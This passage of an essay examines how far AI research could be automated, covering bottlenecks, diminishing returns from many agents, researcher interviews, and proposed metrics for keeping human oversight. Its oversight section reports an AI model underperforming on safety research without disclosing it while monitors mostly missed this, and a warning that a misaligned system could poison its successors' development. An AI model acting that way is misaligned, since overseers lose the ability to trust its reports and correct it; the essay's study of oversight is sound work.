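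The essay argues more broadly that once AI is capable, how fast it transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in the models. Even if this is right, AI could take over directing research inside one company while hospitals and courts changed slowly.

They also argue that finding a bottleneck should be the start of an analysis. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, the next question is how to make trials faster. The same reasoning applies to AI research, where companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is slowing them down. Even if dependence on human judgement seems hard to reduce one year, companies may put in enough money and effort to reduce it by the next.

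### What gets lost as agents multiply

Lambert accepts that models already help to improve themselves, but he disputes that the self-improvement loop will close completely, amplify itself and keep running without losing efficiency. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction uses up more and more of the gains and progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that each extra agent adds less. A researcher can get a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40. Interconnects asks how many could think of 300 to 400 worthwhile tasks for agents every day. Having a model come up with the tasks may not help, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

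Wiblin describes METR's rule of thumb that a model which succeeds on half of its attempts at a set of tasks typically completes about a third of the tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never. If failures were independent, ten attempts at each task would almost always include a success (1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%). Under METR's rule, ten attempts would solve only about two thirds of the tasks, and a thousand would do no better. Similarly, if a panel of ten copies of a reviewer shared a blind spot, all ten would miss the same errors.

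Human researchers share blind spots too. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few had spent time trying to disprove it, and few knew the technique the proof used, which came from a distant branch of mathematics. A system can therefore be valuable if its blind spots differ from people's, even if it has just as many. Companies can also make agents more varied by mixing models or giving agents different starting points, as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. But models trained on much the same text may still share assumptions.

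Lambert's last source of friction is the internal politics of dividing up computing power. He thinks it slows progress only a little, but that better models won't remove it.

Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress has held up less well than his account of the frictions. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, which is hard to reconcile with a linear trend, even allowing for the uncertainty. But that estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Lambert also expected AI to help most. He thought finding new paradigms, such as models that keep learning after training, would be harder, and a faster rise in benchmark scores doesn't show that AI can do that.

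### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had before, and nine were in academia. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Fifteen of them distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because a model can easily produce many. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. A company researcher was more optimistic and expected human time to stop being a major constraint once models can rank their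 own answers.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen recent progress from the inside, and one said that past arguments for a slowdown had turned out to be false. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Academic culture has the opposite bias, since it rewards criticism and can make it professionally risky to talk about an intelligence explosion.

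The study can't show what AI researchers as a whole believe. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random. The interviews also took place before the coding agents of late 2025, which changed many people's minds about how much work they could delegate.

CSET found a similar split at its workshop in July 2025, and traced it to different ideas of how automation works:

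- In one version of a "productivity multiplier" model, AI takes over a growing share of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way.
- In another version, automation also spreads, but returns are too low to sustain the acceleration and progress levels off.
- In an Amdahl's law model, some work resists automation and limits the whole.
- In an "expanding pie" model, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

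The workshop's most important finding was that new evidence may not settle in advance how fast progress will be. People who expect fast progress can blame a model's failures on temporary faults in its tools, while people who expect slow progress can attribute its successes to tasks that were unusually easy to specify, and both explanations are sometimes correct. CSET also warns that data on the highest-level tasks, such as setting direction, may not appear until shortly before full automation. At the time, it knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or for research leadership. TasteVal and TASTE now test some of these abilities, but neither tests whether a system can lead a whole research programme.

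### Decisions people may choose to keep

Even if AI systems could choose questions and judge results as well as people, a company or government might want people to keep doing both so that they can stop or correct the work. If people have to approve the next line of research, they can ask what it is for and refuse it. They can also catch faults in a result if they have to accept it before others build on it.

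Requiring human approval would slow research. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could run complete research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". Keeping human approval may therefore depend on regulation or agreements between companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider allowing continued development only if safety measures are adequate, or limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

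Human approval is only useful if the person understands what they are approving. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow this gap by freeing researchers' time for checking and by leaving detailed logs of what agents did. It can also widen it, because agents produce more work to check and people who no longer do the research themselves lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

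Human review can become a formality when output grows faster than the time available to check it. In a made-up example, a team reviews 100 changes a week for 40 minutes each. One change in a hundred has a serious fault, and the reviewers catch 80% of these faults. Agents then raise the output to 800 changes a week, which leaves five minutes for each, and the reviewers catch only 30%. The number of serious faults that get through each week rises from 0.2 to 5.6, although a person still approves every change. The volume of code is already rising outside AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, received about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

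AI reviewers can do much of this work, and they may catch faults that a hurried person would miss. But people then have to trust the reviewers, and models don't always disclose when their work is poor. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a misaligned system (one with goals its developers didn't intend) could use weak oversight to "poison" the development of its successors. A person who approves the successor from a summary would have little chance of noticing the tampering.

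People could reserve fewer decisions for themselves and examine each one properly. Research programmes, large training runs and new levels of autonomy need approval far less often than code changes, so reviewers could spend days on each of these decisions. A company would still need staff who understood the work in detail, but it might find employing them hard to justify once they no longer did the research.

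### How to tell whether the dependence is shrinking

In work from the research organisation GovAI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five of them relate most directly to direction and evaluation.

| Metric | What it records | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | How well models do AI research tasks, including picking ideas to test | Whether AI could set direction |
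| 7. High-stakes decisions | Staff reports of AI's part in setting research priorities, starting training runs and releasing models | Whether AI does set direction |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Whether people's work is shifting to choosing and checking |
| 9. Faults in AI-generated work | The share of code and analyses with defects, at each level of oversight | Whether human evaluation still improves the work |
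| 14. Permission lists | Which actions agents may take with and without human approval | How much authority people have kept |

The other nine cover matters such as staff numbers, spending, the use of computing power and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. One of them, metric 2, compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks, which would help explain why people are still involved. If AI did just as well alone, a company that kept people involved would have some reason other than the quality of the work.

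Metrics 7, 8 and 14 are among the easiest ways for companies to start tracking oversight. Metric 9 takes the most effort, but it is also the best check on whether review has become a formality. If closely reviewed work has as many faults as unchecked work, the review might be adding nothing. The comparison would need care, though, because companies probably review their riskiest work most closely. It would be particularly concerning if AI's part in high-stakes decisions grew and faults also increased.

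Another indicator, suggested by CSET, is how a company divides its computing power between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI. Because chips are scarce, the division would show how far research leaders trust their agents' choices in practice. It could overstate the agents' independence if people had set the questions for the AI-designed experiments.

Outsiders see little of this. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that companies' voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven, and that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI in companies' own research or don't specify which indicators to report. They recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports to regulators and independent auditors, and placing auditors inside some companies. Confidential reporting would let companies keep their methods secret while outsiders checked whether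 people or AI systems were making the decisions.
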